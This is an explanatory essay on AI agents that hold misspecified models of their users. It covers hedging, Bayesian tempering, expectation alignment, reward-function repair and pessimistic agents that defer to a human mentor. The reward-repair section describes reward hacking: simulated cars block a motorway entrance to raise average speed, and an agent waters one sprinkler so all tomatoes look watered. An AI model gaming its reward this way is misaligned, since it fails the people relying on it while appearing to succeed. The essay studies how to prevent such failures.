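An agent may keep a wrong model whatever alternative it considers, even the true model. Ba proves that a model can persist in this way exactly when an agent using only that model can settle, with positive probability, at a self-confirming equilibrium. At such an equilibrium, the model perfectly predicts the results of the agent's usual actions but may be wrong about other actions. The true model can't predict those results any better, so the agent never switches to it. The wrong model persists against every alternative only if the agent's initial belief is close to the equilibrium belief. If the initial belief is more open, some alternative is certain to replace the model.

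The overconfident worker described earlier ends up at such a point. Ba finds that overconfidence is more likely to survive competition than underconfidence, because it reinforces itself. When the worker lowers their effort, their estimate of the return falls, which justifies the lower effort.

Underconfidence has the opposite effect. Suppose the worker's true ability is 1 but the worker is certain it is 0.5. An effort of 2 produces 6, which implies a return of 6/2.5 = 2.4, so the worker raises effort to 2.4. Output is then 6.8, which implies a return of 2.34, so the worker lowers effort to 2.34.

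In Ba's other application, extremely pessimistic investors stay out of the stock market, where they see nothing that could contradict their beliefs, while extremely optimistic investors trade and gradually learn what the market is like.

These results imply that model switching won't always correct the writing assistant's model of the user. If the assistant sends only medium replies to a user who wants detail, its model predicts the ratings perfectly, so no rival replaces it. If the user rewards the look of thoroughness, no rival replaces the "wants detail" model either, because a correct rival would predict the same ratings.

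Models could instead compete on the payoffs they lead to. In *Which misspecifications persist?*, Fudenberg and Lanzani (2023) study generations of agents that learn from the previous generation's data. Models that lead to better actions become more common. They ask whether the old behaviour survives when a few agents occasionally adopt a broader model.

A broader model can fit the existing data better and still lead to a worse action. Suppose the three-action agent has settled on action 0 and adds a hypothesis with payoffs of −3 for action −1, −0.3 for action 0 and 0 for action 1. This hypothesis fits the agent's data perfectly and makes action 1 look best, but the true payoff of action 1 is −1.3. By switching from action 0 to action 1, the agent loses 1.0 per unit of time. Fudenberg and Lanzani show that dropping a single false assumption can similarly cause agents to overshoot the best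 action.

Newcomers with a broader model can also change the others' behaviour by producing new data, even if they themselves earn less. A group whose members all share the same model and preferences produces data from fewer kinds of action, so it is more likely to keep its mistake. This is a reason to pool data from varied users. But the payoffs in this model are objective, unlike the ratings a company might use to select among versions of an assistant.

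### Hedging against a wrong model

An agent without a better model can still act more cautiously. Lanzani, in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, gives each action a in the agent's list the value

Σ μ(θ) · min over P of { E_P[payoff] + (1/λ) · KL(P ‖ Q_θ(· | a)) }

where μ(θ) is the agent's belief in hypothesis θ. For each hypothesis, the rule looks for an alternative distribution of results P that would make the action do badly. The KL term penalizes alternatives that are far from what the hypothesis predicts. The concern parameter λ sets how seriously the agent takes them. At λ close to 0, the rule reduces to ordinary expected payoff.

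Suppose an assistant can either lightly correct a text, which always earns a reward of 0.6, or rewrite it. Its only hypothesis is that rewriting has a 70% chance of earning 1 and otherwise earns 0.

| Concern λ | Value of rewriting | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | Rewrite |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | Rewrite |
| 1 | 0.58 | Light corrections |
| 5 | 0.24 | Light corrections |

In Lanzani's theory, λ depends on how well the hypotheses have explained the past. An agent that attributes too many failures to chance reaches an ordinary Berk–Nash equilibrium, as if it had no concern. One that reacts too strongly to failures ends up planning for the worst case. A rule based on likelihood ratios lies between these extremes, and Lanzani proves that only this kind of rule gives two guarantees. In the long run, the agent earns at least what a worst-case planner could secure, even if all its hypotheses are false.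 If one of them is true, the agent loses only what it would have lost anyway from incomplete learning.

This agent may still cycle between actions. When its hypotheses explain an action's results well, its concern falls and it moves to a riskier action. If they explain the riskier action's results poorly, its concern rises and it goes back. Lanzani uses this pattern to explain why central banks might alternate between cautious and aggressive policies.

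Hedging doesn't give the agent any new hypotheses, and it can prevent useful tests. At λ = 1, the assistant stops rewriting and so stops learning whether users like its rewrites. Lanzani's main analysis assumes a myopic agent, which ignores this lost information when it chooses an action. The rule also doesn't protect against feedback that the agent predicts well but misreads, because a good fit lowers λ and so reduces hedging.

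### Learning less from feedback that no hypothesis explains

Bobu and colleagues apply a similar idea to robots that people correct by pushing the arm. Their robot uses the Boltzmann model of choice, but estimates β along with the person's preferences. If no preference in its hypothesis set makes a correction likely, the robot estimates a low β, treats the correction as mostly uninformative, and barely changes its belief.

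In an invented example, a robot carrying a cup has two hypotheses: the person wants the cup low, or the person wants it high. The person can push it down, up or sideways. They push it sideways, away from a laptop, which also lowers the cup a little. The robot's features don't include the laptop. Under "low", the down, up and sideways pushes have values of 1, −1 and 0.2, and under "high" the signs are reversed. With β fixed at 3, each sideways push multiplies the odds of "low" by 3.1, so five pushes raise them from even odds to about 300 to 1. If the robot instead assigns equal probability to β being 0 or 3 for each push, the factor is about 1.16, and five pushes raise the odds to about 2 to 1.

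This stops the robot from learning something false, but the robot still doesn't learn about the laptop. It also can't tell whether the person is careless or has a reason the robot doesn't know about. If a wrong hypothesis explains the correction well, the robot remains confident.

A simpler method is to weaken every update. The agent raises the likelihood of each observation to a power η between 0 and 1 before applying Bayes' rule. With η = 0.5, a rating that would have multiplied the writing assistant's odds by 4 multiplies them by 2. After four good ratings and one bad one for long replies, the odds of "wants detail" are 8 to 1 instead of 64 to 1.

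A constant η slows learning without changing its direction, because it scales down the evidence for every hypothesis by the same proportion. If the agent doesn't influence the data, its belief still concentrates on the best-fitting hypotheses. In the three-action example, the drift away from both ends remains, so a patient agent that tests regardless will continue to cycle.

Making old evidence fade has a larger effect. Suppose each rating's contribution to the log odds shrinks by 10% with every new rating, so the agent effectively remembers about ten ratings. If the user's taste reverses after a thousand ratings, the agent's belief catches up after about seven more, whereas ordinary updating could need another thousand. The agent can still be confident in a misreading of the user, though. If 80% of long replies get good ratings, the odds of "wants detail" stay around 4,000 to 1.

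### What a larger hypothesis set costs

Adding the right hypothesis would solve the writing assistant's problem with the user who dislikes both short and long replies. Suppose it adds a third row to its table, with good ratings for 40% of short and long replies and 60% of medium ones. If it tests short and long replies equally often, the third row should lead each of the others by 20 to 1 after about 12 tests. These tests lose an average of 2.4 good ratings in total. Without the third row, the patient assistant loses 0.2 good ratings per reply forever.

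But the designer would have to know which row to add. An assistant that makes no assumptions about how the three lengths are related has to estimate the share of good ratings for each one separately. To tell a length with 60% good ratings from one with 40% at two standard errors, it needs about 48 ratings of each, or 144 for all three. If the best length may also depend on ten yes-or-no features of the request, such as whether it is urgent, there are 1,024 situations and the assistant needs about 147,000 ratings. People in the study of length preferences described in the first section had a median of six conversations each.

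In practice, therefore, an agent has to use a restrictive set of hypotheses. Cho and Kasa note that Savage, who helped found Bayesian decision theory, thought people couldn't even plan a picnic by listing every possibility. Restriction also lets the agent learn quickly with the original two-row table. When one of the rows is true, about four ratings of long replies are enough to reach odds of 20 to 1 in that row's favor.

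### Asking about expectations

Users can supply some of what is missing from the agent's set of hypotheses, if the agent asks the right questions. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) starts from the idea that people choose a reward function because they expect it to produce certain behaviour, but they may be wrong about what the agent can do. In one of the paper's examples, a supervisor confuses two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. Any reward function that looks right to the supervisor then sends the agent to the unsafe state.

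Their agent therefore tries to recover the expectations behind the reward:

1. It works out which plans would be optimal if the user's picture of the task were correct.
2. Situations that none of these plans reach might be ones the user wants to avoid. Situations that all of them reach might be ones the user requires.
3. It looks for a plan that respects all these possible expectations in the real task. If it finds one, it carries it out without asking.
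4. Otherwise, it asks about the situations that cause the conflict, updates its lists and tries again.

For instance, a user who asks an agent to clear an inbox may not mention the signed contracts in it, thinking that the agent can't delete them. None of the plans the user has in mind deletes a contract, so the agent looks for a way to clear the inbox that keeps them. If every way deletes a contract, the agent asks the user. It asks because of this conflict, even if it is confident about what the user wants, unlike an agent that decides whether to ask by calculating the value of information.

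Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the method in five kinds of grid world with up to 144 cells. It asked an average of 1.4 to 14.3 questions, depending on the task, and by construction never violated an expectation. A simplified version of an earlier method that doesn't ask questions violated an average of 0.9 to 6 expectations.

The guarantee holds only if the agent knows how the user pictures the task and how the user plans. If the agent is wrong about the user's picture, it may leave a situation off its lists and never ask about it. In the simulations, users always answered correctly.

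### Repairing a reward function

People may find it easier to recognise bad behaviour than to describe what they expect. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) start with a hand-written reward function and learn a correction to add to it. They train an agent on the current reward, and a person compares its behaviour with that of a reference policy, such as an older controller. A neural network learns the correction from these comparisons, and the cycle repeats.

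A comparison that contradicts the original reward doesn't show whether the preferred behaviour scored too low or the rejected one too high. The method favours the second explanation, because many hand-written rewards fail by scoring unforeseen behaviour too highly. It also favours leaving the reward unchanged where the original already ranked a pair correctly. Both tendencies fade over time, in case the assumption is wrong.

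In one test, a reward for high average speed led self-driving cars to block a motorway entrance so that other cars couldn't join. In another, visiting a sprinkler made all tomatoes look watered. The other two tests concerned pandemic restrictions and insulin doses. On all four tasks, the method outperformed the reference policy. Given the same number of comparisons, it also matched or beat every alternative, including methods that learned a reward from scratch.

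The agent learns so much from the comparisons because they involve what it does under its current reward. Bakshi and Bose's planner improved for the same reason. In further tests with a randomly initialized reference policy, the method still did at least as well as the alternatives.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that once the agent's behaviour stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes that comparisons are noiseless and reflect how far each behaviour falls short of the best one, which they call a strong assumption in their setting. They also prove a limit on total regret, but for a version with extra optimistic exploration that the experiments didn't use. On the insulin task, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually worsened the results, so the reward still contained errors that the agent could find.

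The simulated judges made random errors but on average preferred what was truly better. If judges systematically prefer replies that look thorough, the repair will build that preference into the reward.

### Where new hypotheses come from

In Cho and Kasa's account, theorists persuade policymakers to add good models to the list, and the bank uses its tests only to choose among them. The bank did not invent the model that has no trade-off. The obedient robot that checked its first orders for missing features has the same limitation, since it can detect that a feature is missing but can't identify it.

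An agent could search for new hypotheses by making small changes to its current ones. Ba's results are encouraging if the changes can go in any direction, because whenever some rival could displace a model, a very similar rival could too, namely a mixture of the model with a little of the truth. The search is much less reliable if the agent varies only the numbers in a fixed formula. A seller who thinks demand follows a straight line may keep that line because no nearby line fits better, even though a slight curve would. Similarly, the writing assistant could adjust every number in its table and still not discover that its user wants long replies about law and short ones about cooking.

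People also tend to look for new hypotheses too close to what they already believe. Fudenberg and Lanzani report that in experiments by Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel, people who saw evidence their model couldn't explain adjusted it slightly but didn't usually find the right model.

### Experiments that cannot be undone

A model check also needs data from informative actions, and some of those actions may do harm that the agent can't undo by correcting its beliefs later. The writing assistant needed 16 long replies to reject both of its hypotheses. If each reply had a 3% chance of driving the user away permanently, the chance of losing the user before the check finished would be 39%.

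Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove a general version of this problem. If an agent is guaranteed to eventually become optimal in any computable environment, then under an assumption about the real environment, it will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. This happens because the guarantee requires the agent to keep trying everything.

Cohen and Hutter propose a pessimistic agent that can hand a choice to a human mentor. The agent keeps its most probable hypotheses, enough to cover, say, 95% of its belief, and judges each plan by the worst result that any of them predicts. If its best plan looks worse than what it expects the mentor to achieve, it tends to let the mentor act and learns from the result.

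Suppose an agent has three hypotheses about the value of a plan to reorganise a user's files. The plan is worth 0.9 under the first, which has probability 0.60, and 0.7 under the second, which has probability 0.36. Under the third, which has probability 0.04, the plan destroys the files and is worth 0. The agent expects the mentor to achieve 0.6. An ordinary agent would go ahead because the plan's average value is 0.79. A pessimistic agent that covers 95% of its belief would also go ahead, because it considers only the first two hypotheses and the lower value is 0.7. A pessimistic agent that covers 99% also considers the third hypothesis, so it hands the choice to the mentor.

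Cohen and Hutter prove that, with high probability, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will not cause any kind of event that has never happened before. Its performance eventually becomes at least as good as the mentor's, and the chance that it hands a choice to the mentor falls towards zero. It may never do much better than the mentor, because it won't risk experiments that the mentor avoids.

These proofs assume that the agent's hypotheses include the truth. If they don't, the agent may stop consulting the mentor while it is still wrong. It could return control to the mentor whenever a model check rejects all its hypotheses. The writing assistant would typically do this after about 16 long replies to the user who dislikes both extremes. But no check of the ratings would trigger it with the user who rewards replies for looking thorough, so the mentor would have to judge those replies by evidence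 other than the ratings.
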